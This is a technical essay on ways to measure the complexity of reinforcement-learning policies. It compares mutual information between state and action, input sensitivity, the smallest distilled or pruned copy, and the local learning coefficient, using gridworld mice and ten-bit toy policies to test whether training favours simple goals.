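The agent can also use less information by changing where it goes. In one simulated driving task, agents with a tight limit on information overtook fewer cars. In another, they stayed farther behind the car in front, because they needed more bits per observation once another car was within 15 metres.

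On a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, the method had a return of 3,562. A recurrent network without the learned prediction reached 1,978, and two methods that compress each observation separately reached about 530. Agents under the same limit can therefore differ greatly in skill, depending on whether they can use information they already have.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent acting only on its own predictions, without new observations, loses at most R_max · √(C/2) of its return, where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information used per episode. Once C reaches 2, the bound allows a loss of R_max and so guarantees nothing. At 0.3 bits per observation, this takes fewer than ten steps. The experiments are better evidence, since the compressed agents kept more of their reward than the alternatives when observations were missing.

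### Estimating it from data

The obvious way to estimate I(S;A) is to count how often each action follows each state and put the frequencies into the formula. This "plug-in" estimate is too high when there are many states. Suppose an agent sees ten-bit states and chooses each action by flipping a fair coin, so the true value is zero. A state that occurs only once in the log appears to determine its action completely. With 1,024 logged actions, the estimate averages about 0.6 bits, and with 10,000 it is still about 0.08 bits.

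Gershman and Lai had only 9 to 15 trials per picture, so they used a Bayesian estimate that averages over the probabilities consistent with the counts. They chose a prior under which most combinations of picture and key are rare, which suits a task with one correct key per picture but may not suit other tasks.

For a neural network, one can usually read the action probabilities directly from the output in each state. That removes most of the bias, because only the overall frequencies p(a) remain to be estimated. If p(a) is hard to calculate, for example because actions are continuous, one can substitute any other distribution m(a):

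average of [ log π(a|s) − log m(a) ] = I(S;A) + D(p‖m)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖m), measures how far m is from p. It is never negative, so the result is an upper bound on I(S;A). In the two-state example, assuming both actions are equally common gives 0.331 bits instead of 0.249. Soft Actor-Critic's reward for randomness amounts to a penalty on this looser bound. The bound in *Robust Predictable Control* is looser still for this purpose, because it also includes information about the state that reaches the agent's internal representation but doesn't affect the action.

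As with compression, the agent with the higher upper bound may have the lower true value, in this case because m fits it poorly.

The result also depends on how the states are weighted. Wu and Sims use the states the agent visits, while Tishby and Polani weight all states equally when they calculate p(a). For example, we can compare the mouse that goes left to the wall and then up with the mouse that moves to the cheese's row and then along it. Over the 120 states with the cheese in the top left corner, weighted equally, both have a value of 0.41 bits. Over all 14,520 states, the first has 0.44 bits and the second has 1.41 bits.

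Weighting states by how often an agent visits them also makes two agents hard to compare, because agents with different policies visit different states. A cautious driving agent may use little information about its state only because it avoids traffic. To compare the policies themselves, one should evaluate both agents on the same states.

### One value for three different rules

The first-bit policy, the parity policy and the random table are all deterministic and take each action in half the states. Their state-action information is therefore exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two actions.

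The large gap in program length between the random table and the other two policies has no effect on I(S;A). *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) calls a summary of the state "exactly action-sufficient" if an agent that sees only the summary always chooses the same action as one that sees everything. A one-bit summary is enough for each of the three policies. It is the first bit for one, the parity for another and the table's entry for the third. I(S;A) counts the bits in the summary, but not the work or memory needed to produce it.

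Gershman and Lai describe policy complexity as the amount of memory needed to specify a policy. That can't mean the memory needed to store the rule, or the random table would have a much higher value than parity. The difference is illustrated by the data they analysed, which Collins and colleagues had first reported, from 49 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 36 healthy people. Subjects learned the correct keys for two to six pictures at a time. With three keys, a perfect policy for six pictures, two per key, uses log2(3) or 1.58 bits per action, the same as a perfect policy for three pictures with one key each. But subjects fell further short of the optimal trade-off when there were more pictures, and Gershman and Lai's model did not reproduce this. They attribute the shortfall mainly to imperfect learning. That would make sense if a longer list of associations is harder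 to learn, a difficulty that I(S;A) doesn't measure.

The measure also doesn't identify an agent's goal. A mouse that reverses every move of the cheese-seeking mouse, going down instead of up and right instead of left, runs away from the cheese. With all states equally weighted, its value is still 1.41 bits, because renaming the actions doesn't change how strongly they depend on the state. Similarly, a mouse that heads for the top right corner can have the same value as one that heads for the top left.

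### What a channel cost can tell us

Lai and Gershman have a good reply to the complaint about the random table. They distinguish policy complexity from the amount of data needed to learn a policy and from the number of operations needed to run it. They treat a policy as a channel from state to action, and policy complexity, I(S;A), as the amount of information it carries. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* describes this channel as an encoder that turns the state into a codeword and a decoder that turns the codeword into an action. The random table needs a complicated encoder, but its codeword is only one bit long.

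The theoretical basis is Shannon's result that mutual information is the minimum expected number of bits for error-free transmission, as *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* describes it. Tishby and Polani point out that such theorems generally concern long sequences. I(S;A) is therefore best read as an average over many decisions, and a single decision may need more bits.

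When treated as the amount of information a channel must carry, the measure helps predict which mistakes a limited agent will make, where it needs accurate observations and how much worse it would do if its sensors could send fewer bits. Researchers could also use it to test whether training favours policies that rely less on the state. Lai and Gershman's shared-key task is a good model for such a test, because it offers two equally rewarded actions and lets researchers observe which one the learner prefers.

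One can also apply the measure to part of the state. Once the mouse's own position is known, the cheese's position gives no information about the corner-seeker's action. It gives 1.06 bits about the action of the cheese-seeker that moves to the cheese's row first, when all states have equal weight. This distinguishes the two mice without any judgement about which goal is simpler. But the value is also 1.06 bits for the mouse that runs away from the cheese, so the measure shows that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, not whether the mouse is trying to reach it.

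## Sensitivity of a policy to small changes in its input

The first-bit policy, the parity policy and the random table use the same amount of state information, but they react differently when the state changes slightly. Flipping any of the state's ten bits changes the parity policy's action, while only flipping the first bit changes the first-bit policy's action.

For a policy with two actions, the sensitivity at a state is the number of single-bit flips that change the action. The average sensitivity is the mean over all states:

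AS(f) = (1/2^N) · Σ_x (number of bits i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped))

The average number of single-bit flips that change the action is 1 for the first-bit policy and 10 for parity, the highest possible value for ten bits. In the random table, each of the ten possible flips changes the action with probability 512/1,023, so the average is about 5.

For comparison, the majority policy takes action 1 if the state has more ones than zeros. A flip can change its action only if the state has five or six ones. The 252 states with five ones each have five flips that change the action, and the 210 states with six ones each have six, for an average of about 2.5 per state (2,520/1,024). The exceptions policy takes action 0 everywhere except in 50 states drawn at random.

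| Policy | Average sensitivity | States where no flip matters | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 0.9 | about 590 | about 284 bits |
| First bit | 1 | 0 | one line of code |
| Majority | 2.5 | 562 | one line of code |
| Random table | 5 | about 1 | about 1,019 bits |
| Parity | 10 | 0 | one line of code |

Average sensitivity is neither an upper nor a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity. Parity is twice as sensitive as the random table but has a far shorter description. The exceptions policy is less sensitive than the first-bit policy but takes hundreds of bits to describe.

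*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete version of smoothness. It also notes that measures of sensitivity are polynomially related to other complexity measures, such as decision tree depth, which is the number of bits one may have to check to know the output. These relations apply to sensitivity at the most sensitive state, not to average sensitivity. For example, the exceptions policy has low average sensitivity, but a decision tree for it must check all ten bits in some states.

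### Observations that aren't bits

A robot's sensor readings are continuous, so measuring sensitivity to them requires derivatives instead of bit flips. The input Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, and its norm measures how strongly the outputs respond to a tiny change in the input. If the agent picks the best of several discrete actions, a tiny change almost never alters its choice, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere. The Jacobian must then use the action probabilities, or the scores from which the network computes them, as its outputs.

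Doubling all of a policy's action scores doubles their Jacobian norm but doesn't change which action scores highest. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) makes the general point that output sensitivity can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs.

Another option is to add noise to the observation and measure how much the action changes. This works for discrete actions too, but the result depends on the amount of noise and on whether one compares action probabilities or sampled actions. For the mouse that moves up or left with equal probability everywhere, the noise doesn't change the probabilities, but two sampled actions will differ half the time.

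Chang and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by comparing sensitivities to different frequencies. In an image, low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies are fine detail. They blend one frequency band of an image into another image in small steps, add up the changes in the network's score and divide the total by the size of the change in the image. Their measure of simplicity is the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity. When they made the units of one pretrained image classifier progressively smoother, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an earlier measure that doesn't separate frequencies stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. The ratio rose less steadily in a larger model. They didn't test policies, and an agent may need fine detail if its target is a few pixels wide.

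### Effective degree along a path

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure how much a network's output bends between two inputs. They take two inputs x₁ and x₂ from the data and evaluate the network at several points on the straight line between them, α·x₁ + (1 − α)·x₂. They then fit a sum of Chebyshev polynomials to the outputs:

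P(α) = c₀T₀ + c₁T₁ + ... + c_K T_K

T₀ is constant, T₁ is a straight line, and each later polynomial has one more bend than the one before. The effective degree is

ED = Σ |c_k| · k

averaged over many pairs of inputs. A normalised version divides by Σ |c_k|. For example, if the probability of an action rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, then c₀ and c₁ are both 0.5 and the effective degree is 0.5. If the probability starts at 1 and twice falls to 0 and returns, following 0.5 + 0.5·T₄, the effective degree is 2.

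As a check, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 5, and obtained effective degrees of 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92. Doubling the outputs roughly doubled these values but hardly changed the normalised ones.

They also followed a small transformer as it learned division modulo 97 from 30% of the possible examples. Networks on this task first memorise the examples and only much later learn a rule that works on the rest. The effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked around the time the error on unseen examples dropped, and then fell. The size of the weights only increased, so after the peak the network became simpler as measured by effective degree but not by weight size.

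The paths are a problem for agents because they can pass through inputs the agent will never encounter. For example, the midpoint between two frames of a maze game is an image with two half-transparent mice. The choice of inputs also affects results. When Zhang and colleagues used effective degree as a training penalty on an image task, it raised accuracy from 87.8% to 90.8% with paths between real images, but did not raise it with paths between images of random noise.

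### Do networks prefer insensitive functions?

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study which functions a transformer computes when its weights are random. Instead of the average, they count the inputs at which no single flip changes the output. They prove that, with probability 1, a random transformer has at least

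N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

such inputs once the input length N is large enough, where D is the width of the network and L its number of layers. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it on arbitrarily long inputs have zero volume. This isn't just because most functions are insensitive. A Boolean function drawn at random has even one such input only about 63% of the time.

The first-bit policy has no such inputs, so the theorem excludes it too, despite its average sensitivity of 1. For a width of 64 and two layers, the formula gives N^10.75. At N = 10, this far exceeds the total number of possible inputs, so the theorem does not apply to inputs that short. In experiments at moderate input lengths, Kövér and colleagues found that trained transformers learn the first-bit and majority functions but fail on parity, and that the bias towards low sensitivity persists after training.

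These results support a version of the bias towards simpler functions that Carlsmith mentioned in randomly initialised networks, but here "simpler" means less sensitive to changes in the input. A preference for functions with short programs would have favoured parity.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers trained on inputs with some bits corrupted by noise, paired with the correct outputs for the clean inputs. The best predictor for noisy inputs often has lower sensitivity than the true rule. Across 3,200 randomly generated functions that depend on only a few bits, transformers tended to do worse at learning the true rule when this difference in sensitivity was larger. However, the less sensitive predictor also has a lower error on the noisy training data, so a network could learn it without any preference for simplicity.

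An experiment by Zhang and colleagues, designed to make their penalty fail, comes closer to a clean comparison. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, and the two halves predicted the label equally well. After ordinary training, randomising the digits cut accuracy from 99.85% to 48%, while randomising the photographs had no effect, so the classifier was relying on the digits. Adding the effective-degree penalty changed almost nothing. The result fits the simplicity claim if digits are simpler than photographs, but it concerns the features a classifier uses, not an agent's goal.

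### Sensitivity in reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues also applied their penalty to agents in four video games with randomly generated levels: Dodgeball, Fruitbot, Jumper and StarPilot. They trained the agents on 500 levels of each game with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to predict future reward. They then tested the agents on unseen levels, with three random seeds per agent. The penalty raised final performance on these levels in three of the games and sped up learning in Jumper.

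The penalty applied only to the network that chooses actions. Forcing the network that predicts reward to be smooth could make its predictions worse, because predicted reward often has to change suddenly, for example at the edge of a cliff. The same objection can apply to actions, since an agent near a cliff may need to turn abruptly.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study whether a reward for randomness makes policies less sensitive. They trained agents with PPO to control two simulated chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equations, with ten agents at each of five levels of the randomness bonus. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the agents had the same objective after that. Training used exact observations. Afterwards, they added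 noise and measured the relative increase in cost:

(cost with noise − cost without noise) / cost without noise

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues compared the policies' robustness with the product of the norms of the network's layers, which is an upper bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In the Lorenz system, a larger bonus for randomness generally gave more robust policies and a smaller product. In the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky system, both improved as the bonus grew, then worsened at the highest bonus. The product therefore tracked robustness even where more randomness stopped helping, although it may be far above the network's true sensitivity. They also measured sensitivity to changes in the weights, which is a different property.

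Agents with the same objective for the last three quarters of training ended up with different sensitivities, depending on how training began. Neither experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning favours insensitive policies. One penalised complexity directly, and in the other, agents without a bonus were less robust than those with a moderate one.

### Where the action changes

A deterministic policy divides the states into regions, one or more for each action, and the action changes only at the boundaries between them. For ten-bit states, average sensitivity measures the total size of these boundaries. There are 5,120 pairs of states that differ in one bit. The first-bit policy assigns different actions to the two states in 512 of these pairs, the random table in about 2,560, and parity in all 5,120.

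Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the regions and their actions completely determine the policy. One can therefore describe a policy by stating where its action changes and which action applies on each side. For example, a shop that reorders whenever its stock falls below 20 has a policy with one boundary, whether its warehouse holds a hundred items or a million.

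Pokou measures a policy's complexity by adding the number of connected regions, the number of pairs of actions whose regions touch, and the average number of regions per action. Suppose the states have a natural order, the best action shifts in one direction along it, and each action's region is convex. Each action then has one region, and the total grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, regardless of the number of state dimensions.

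Each boundary counts once towards this total, whatever its shape, although a very jagged one could take far more bits to describe than a flat one. The assumptions suit problems such as managing stock or queues, but mazes often violate them, because walls can divide the states where an action is best into many separate regions.

Pokou also shows that if each action's estimated value is off by at most ε, the best action can change only where its lead over the second-best is at most 2ε. Where two actions are nearly equally good, training does little to determine where the boundary between them lies, so a policy can have a large boundary without losing much reward.

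### The same goal with different sensitivities

The gridworld mouse is an extreme case of this. To reach the top left corner, it can go left to the wall and then up. It can also treat the grid as a chessboard, going left from black cells and up from white ones until it reaches a wall, which it then follows to the corner. Both routes are as short as possible, so both policies pursue the same goal and earn the same reward when the cheese is in the corner.

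We can measure a policy's sensitivity by counting how many one-cell moves of the mouse or the cheese would change the mouse's action, averaged over all 14,520 states. Of the two corner-seekers, the mouse that goes left and then up scores 0.18, and the chessboard mouse scores 3.1. The cheese-seeker that moves to the cheese's row and then along it scores 0.61, between the two corner-seekers, so sensitivity can't rank the two goals without a rule for choosing one policy per goal. The mouse that runs away by reversing all the cheese-seeker's moves also scores 0.61.

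Adding walls can make the best policy more sensitive while the goal and its reward function, "the mouse is in the cheese's cell", stay the same. If a wall separates two neighbouring cells, the shortest routes to the cheese from those cells may start in opposite directions, so an agent that always takes the shortest route has to switch its action between them.

Sensitivity is better suited to testing claims about policies than about goals. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner of an open grid, every route made up of left and up moves earns the same reward. Researchers could then check whether trained mice learn the less sensitive policies more often than chance would predict. This would be evidence that training favours less sensitive policies, but not that it favours simple goals, since all those policies have the same goal.

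## The smallest model that can reproduce a policy

Another way to measure a policy is to look for the smallest model that behaves like it. This requires a family of models (such as decision trees or neural networks), a measure of size, a set of states with a weight for each, and a tolerance. The complexity of a policy π is then

C(π) = min { size(m) : m is in the family and the average of d(π(·|s), m(·|s)) is at most ε }

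Here m is a candidate model, d measures how much its action probabilities in state s differ from the policy's, and ε is the tolerance. For deterministic policies, d can be 0 where the actions agree and 1 where they don't, so ε is the share of states in which m may act differently from the policy.

If the family contains every program and the tolerance is zero, this measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity. A narrower family makes the search more practical, but the result then depends on the family. It also depends heavily on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, "always take action 0" is an acceptable copy of the exceptions policy, and the 284 bits that describe the policy exactly are no longer needed.

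### Training a smaller copy

For neural networks, the usual way to search for a small copy is distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher):

1. Run the teacher and record the states it visits and its action probabilities in each.
2. Train a smaller student on those states to minimise the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ π(a|s) · log [π(a|s) / m(a|s)].
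3. Let the student act, record the states it reaches, look up what the teacher would do there, and continue training on the larger set.
4. If the student is within the tolerance, repeat with a smaller one. The break point lies between the smallest student that passes and the next size down.

The third step matters because small errors take the student to states the teacher never visits. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane provides no examples of how to get back from the edge. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2024) measured the effect with students about a quarter of the teacher's size. On four video games with randomly generated levels, students trained on the teacher's states kept 72% of its score, and students trained on their own states kept 78%. On Atari games the figures were 86% and 94%, and on simulated robots both were 99%. Spigler's own method, which also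 trains the student on the game's reward, kept 93%, 97% and 99% on the three sets of tasks, respectively.

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) did the early work on Atari games. They used only states from the teacher's play, with 5% random actions for variety. Their teachers output a predicted return for each action instead of probabilities. Rusu and colleagues divided these predictions by 0.01 before converting them to probabilities, which exaggerates small differences. Without the division, predictions of 5.00 and 5.02 would give probabilities of 49.5% and 50.5%. With it, they give 12% and 88%.

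The table lists the students' scores as a percentage of the teacher's, with the average taken over ten games.

| Student's parameters | Share of teacher's | Average | Freeway | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 428,000 | 25% | 108% | 104% | 79% |
| 113,000 | 7% | 102% | 104% | 49% |
| 62,000 | 4% | 84% | 104% | 21% |

A student needs fewer than 62,000 parameters to keep 90% of the teacher's score on Freeway but more than 428,000 on Space Invaders, a difference that the average across games doesn't show.

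Developers now use the same method on language models. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes students with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, distilled from teachers with up to 235 billion. It treats the students as differing systematically from their teacher and uses the differences to make exploration more varied, so these students are not close copies by the definition above.

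### When a small student fails

A student model can fail to reproduce a policy because it is too small or because training didn't find the right weights, and only the first kind of failure is evidence of the policy's complexity.

Sun and Fazli (2019), in *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the teacher and student at the same time and added the game's reward to the student's training. They reused Rusu and colleagues' network sizes. In Space Invaders, their student with 4% of the teacher's parameters reached 94% of its teacher's best score, while Rusu and colleagues' student of that size had reached 21%. They also tried a student with only 1.7% of the teacher's parameters on three games, and its best scores were 92% to 96% of the teacher's. The two studies' percentages are relative to different teachers, and Sun and Fazli trained for far fewer epochs, so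 some of the improvement may come from having a weaker teacher to match. But the earlier result clearly doesn't show the limit of what a network of that size can do.

On the training levels of the four games with generated levels, Spigler's students with the same architecture as the teacher kept only 76% to 88% of its score, depending on the method. These students could have reproduced the teacher, since the same weights would work in both networks. If a smaller student falls short by a similar amount, its size may not be the cause.

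No single training method is reliably best either. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Green, Vineyard and Koç, 2019) compared small networks that were trained directly on Atari games, distilled from a teacher, or distilled and then trained further. In Riverraid, the smallest network averaged 9,408 points when trained directly, 11,256 when distilled, and 15,593 when distilled and trained further, compared with the teacher's 13,916. In Q\*bert, the further training roughly halved the distilled network's score.

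Like a compressed length, the measure is only an upper bound, because a student's failure to reproduce the policy doesn't prove that a larger student is necessary.

### Cutting a network down

Pruning removes parts of the trained network. Researchers also use it to isolate the mechanism of a single behaviour, but here the pruned network must reproduce the whole policy.

Removing individual weights leaves a sparse network, and its description must include which weights remain. If 6,210 of 73,986 weights remain, for example, recording their positions alone takes about 31,000 bits. Removing whole units avoids most of these extra bits because the result is an ordinary smaller network.

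Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, pruned a simulated driving policy from 73,986 to 6,210 parameters by keeping the units with the largest weights. They tested it for eight episodes on each of five tasks, which ranged from following a lane to stopping at a sign while pedestrians crossed. The pruned network failed all five tasks, which the original network had passed.

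They then distilled the original policy into the pruned network. The network passed every task when the training states came from all five tasks. When the states came from only the hardest task, which combined pedestrians and a stop sign, it completed every episode of the two tasks with a stop sign and no episodes of the other three. The pruned network and its two distilled versions each had 6,210 parameters, so someone who tested only the version without distillation would have set the break point too high.

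Counting parameters also leaves out how precisely each one must be stored. When Irfan and colleagues reduced the distilled network from 32 to 16 bits per parameter, it still passed all five tasks. At 8 bits it failed both stop-sign tasks, although the larger original network passed all five at that precision. The smallest copy that passed therefore takes up about 99,000 bits, so this measure is far too coarse to detect the 50-bit difference that Carlsmith roughly estimates between two goals.

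### Trees, formulas and finite-state machines

The copy can be a neural network, but it can also be a decision tree, a finite-state machine or a linear policy. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, and the end of each branch, called a leaf, gives an action. A finite-state machine reads its input one piece at a time, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and selects an action based on its current internal state. A linear policy selects an action by comparing weighted sums of its inputs.

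The ten-bit policies show how much the choice of model family matters. In the table, each question in a tree tests one bit, each machine reads all ten bits in order before acting, and the sizes are for models that reproduce the policy exactly.

| Policy | Decision tree | Finite-state machine | Linear policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 2 leaves | 3 states | possible |
| Majority | 462 leaves | 6 states | possible |
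| Parity | 1,024 leaves | 2 states | impossible |
| Random table | several hundred leaves | over 100 states | impossible |

A finite-state machine for parity only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd. A tree can't merge branches once they have split, so it needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 states. Parity is thus the simplest of the four policies for a finite-state machine and the most complex for a tree, since even the random table needs a smaller tree.

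Finite-state machines are a natural choice for copying recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Extracting a machine involves rounding the network's memory to a limited number of codes, running the agent, and recording which code follows which after each observation. Codes that always lead to the same actions can then be merged. If the record covers every combination of code and observation, merging finds the smallest equivalent machine, which distillation into a neural network can't guarantee. Rounding is still a source of error, because finer rounding produces more codes and coarser rounding can change the policy.

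The evidence from trained agents is mixed for decision trees. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled policies for ten standard control tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, then removed branches as long as the tree maintained its score. A tree with six leaves was enough to balance a pole on a cart. Even before pruning, trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned only 56% and 46% of the original policy's reward on two simulated running robots.

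The lunar lander results show that a break point may not be well defined. The tree earned 90% of the teacher's reward with 1,024 leaves, 52% with 121 and 78% with 32. A search that stopped at the first large drop would have missed the 32-leaf tree, which was smaller and better than the 121-leaf tree. Some of the difference is probably noise, since scores varied widely between episodes.

The weighting of states can also change a tree's size. *SPOT* (2025) describes VIPER, an extraction method that uses the teacher's predicted returns to concentrate on states where the choice of action matters most. VIPER produces smaller and more accurate trees than plain imitation, but part of the reduction in size may come from giving less weight to the other states. Tree size then mainly measures the policy's complexity in the states VIPER emphasizes.

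Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared families on a larger scale. They distilled agents into about 40,000 small policies, including linear policies, trees and networks with as few as two units per layer. They then rewrote the policies as plain Python programs, without loops or array operations, and counted the bytes to compare sizes across families. A small network gave the best balance of size and reward for the lunar lander, and a tree did so for the video game Pong. In Seaquest, a game with 180 input numbers, none of the small policies reached the target score. Using one language makes sizes comparable, but the choice of language affects which policies come out smaller, as it does for Kolmogorov complexity.

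A language is most biased towards particular policies when someone designs it for the task. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) study simulated grazing animals, each controlled by a network with 300 weights. They translate these networks into formulas of at most 30 symbols and score each formula by how often it chooses the same action as the network. In their language, "move towards the most grass" takes six symbols: one for "choose the largest" and five for the amounts of grass in each direction and underfoot. A decision tree that tests one amount at a time can't reproduce this rule exactly at any size, because the rule compares amounts that vary continuously.

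### Matching the score or matching the actions

Most of these experiments tested whether the student earned as much reward as the teacher, which is a weaker requirement than choosing the same actions. Some students did better than their teachers, so they weren't faithful copies, though they may be better policies. For example, Ringer and Tokic's tree for one version of the lunar lander averaged 233 points, compared with 149 for the network it imitated.

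With the cheese in the corner, the mouse that goes left and then up and the chessboard mouse both always take a shortest path, but they choose different moves in 50 of the 120 states. A tree that tests one coordinate at a time needs two leaves to copy the first mouse. It needs at least 100 to copy the chessboard mouse, because that mouse's actions always differ between neighbouring cells away from the walls. If the student only has to match the reward, two leaves are enough for either mouse.

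Students that also learn from reward, such as Spigler's and Sun and Fazli's, can only be used for the weaker requirement. They may learn something from the reward that they didn't learn from the teacher, and then their size reflects the complexity of a good policy for the task instead of the complexity of the teacher's policy.

Close agreement on actions doesn't guarantee a good score either. Irfan and colleagues found that one compressed driving policy matched the original's actions better than another but drove more dangerously. It crossed stop lines where the other stopped and never restarted. A third policy completed all five driving tasks but would have failed their test of agreement. An average over states doesn't reflect that a small error at a stop line matters much more than the same error on an open road.

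### Comparing the corner with the cheese

To find out whether seeking the corner is simpler than seeking the cheese, we could take a separate mouse for each goal and find the smallest model that reproduces each mouse's policy. For a fair comparison, both searches must use the same model family, error tolerance and states, including states where the two goals require different moves.

The table gives the size of an exact decision tree for the mouse that goes left and then up, and for the mouse that moves to the cheese's row and then along it.

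| States | Inputs | Tests allowed | Corner-seeker | Cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Both positions | One coordinate at a time | 2 leaves | 2 leaves |
| All | Both positions | One coordinate at a time | 2 leaves | at least 130 leaves |
| All | Both positions | Comparing two coordinates | 2 leaves | 4 leaves |
| All | Cheese's position and the mouse's offset from it | One number at a time | at least 22 leaves | 4 leaves |

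When the cheese is always in the corner, the two trees are the same size. The copy of the cheese-seeker is a corner-seeker, because "up until the wall, then left" matches all of the cheese-seeker's moves in those 120 states. A student that learns only from the training states can therefore pursue a different goal from its teacher.

The tolerance can also hide the difference. If the cheese is outside the corner in only 10% of the weighted states, a corner-seeker would count as a copy of the cheese-seeker under a tolerance of 10%. It is safer to apply the tolerance separately to the states where the goals disagree.

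When all states count equally, the corner-seeker is simpler if the inputs are the positions of the mouse and the cheese, but the cheese-seeker is simpler if the inputs include the mouse's offset from the cheese, even though both sets of inputs contain the same information. Using the same model family for both goals therefore makes the comparison fair, but the result still depends on the family. For a claim about what training favours, the most relevant model is probably a smaller version of the agent's own network, trained from scratch on the observations the agent received. Using a small update to a pretrained model would measure something different, because the update can draw on what the model has already learned.

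Because both small and large policies can achieve the same goal, a comparison of goals should use the smallest model that achieves each goal about equally well, by any route. For this purpose, matching the reward is the right requirement, as long as each model is scored on its own goal. That model's size reflects the complexity of pursuing the goal competently, including everything the model needs to find its way, and the goal itself may be only a small part of that.

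## How much of weight space performs equally well

Distillation and pruning are ways to find a smaller network that behaves like the trained one. Another approach is to keep the network at its full size and ask how precisely training had to set its weights. If large changes to most of the weights barely affect performance, specifying the network takes little information, however many weights it has.

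The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much of weight space near a trained network's weights performs equally well. It comes from singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Lau, Furman and colleagues adapted it to individual trained networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023).

### From volume to an exponent

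Take a network with trained weights w\* at a minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. Let V(ε) be the volume of that region. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases the formula also has a factor that depends on log ε.) Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to pick out the smaller region. A lower λ means a simpler solution.

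If a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the region within a tolerance ε is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. In a regular model, where every change to the d parameters changes the model's behaviour, the loss rises quadratically in every direction and λ is d/2. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the region is a cross that shrinks slowly as the tolerance falls, and λ is only 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the disc covers 0.008% of the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1, while the cross covers 19%.

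Researchers had already used the flatness of a minimum as a measure of simplicity, usually calculating it from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. But for w₁²w₂⁴ every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the standard formula, which takes the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, is undefined. Curvature can also change when behaviour doesn't. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the curvature but not the output. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables, because such a change affects c but not the exponent.

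### When a better policy overtakes a simpler one

Elliott and colleagues extend the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with the regret G(w), the gap between the best possible expected return and the return of the policy with weights w. Their theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which doesn't settle on one set of weights but spreads probability over all of them. After n episodes, the probability of w is proportional to

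φ(w) · exp(−n · G_n(w))

where φ(w) is its probability before training and G_n(w) is its regret as estimated from the episodes. Earlier policies produced those episodes, so the estimate gives more weight to an episode that the policy being judged would have been more likely to produce.

The free energy of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of its total probability, before dividing by the total for all weights. The learner favours regions with low free energy. Around a minimum, the free energy is approximately

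F ≈ n · G_n + λ · log n

The second term comes from the volume formula. The exponential is tiny unless a weight setting's regret is within roughly 1/n of the minimum. The volume of such settings is about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ · log n.

Suppose policy 1 is simple but has a high regret, and policy 2 is complex but has a low regret. They are equally probable when

n · G₁ + λ₁ · log n = n · G₂ + λ₂ · log n

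Collecting the terms gives the critical number of episodes n\*:

n\* / log n\* = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂) = δλ / δG

The learner favours the simpler policy below n\* and the better one above it, because n grows faster than log n. Elliott and colleagues conclude that avoidable regret doesn't necessarily result from poor optimisation, since the simpler policy may be more probable given the data so far.

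This makes the simplicity claim precise, at least for policies. If two policies earn the same reward in training, δG is zero and the learner favours the simpler one however many episodes it trains on. If only a few training levels distinguish them, δG is small and n\* is large.

### Three stages in one gridworld

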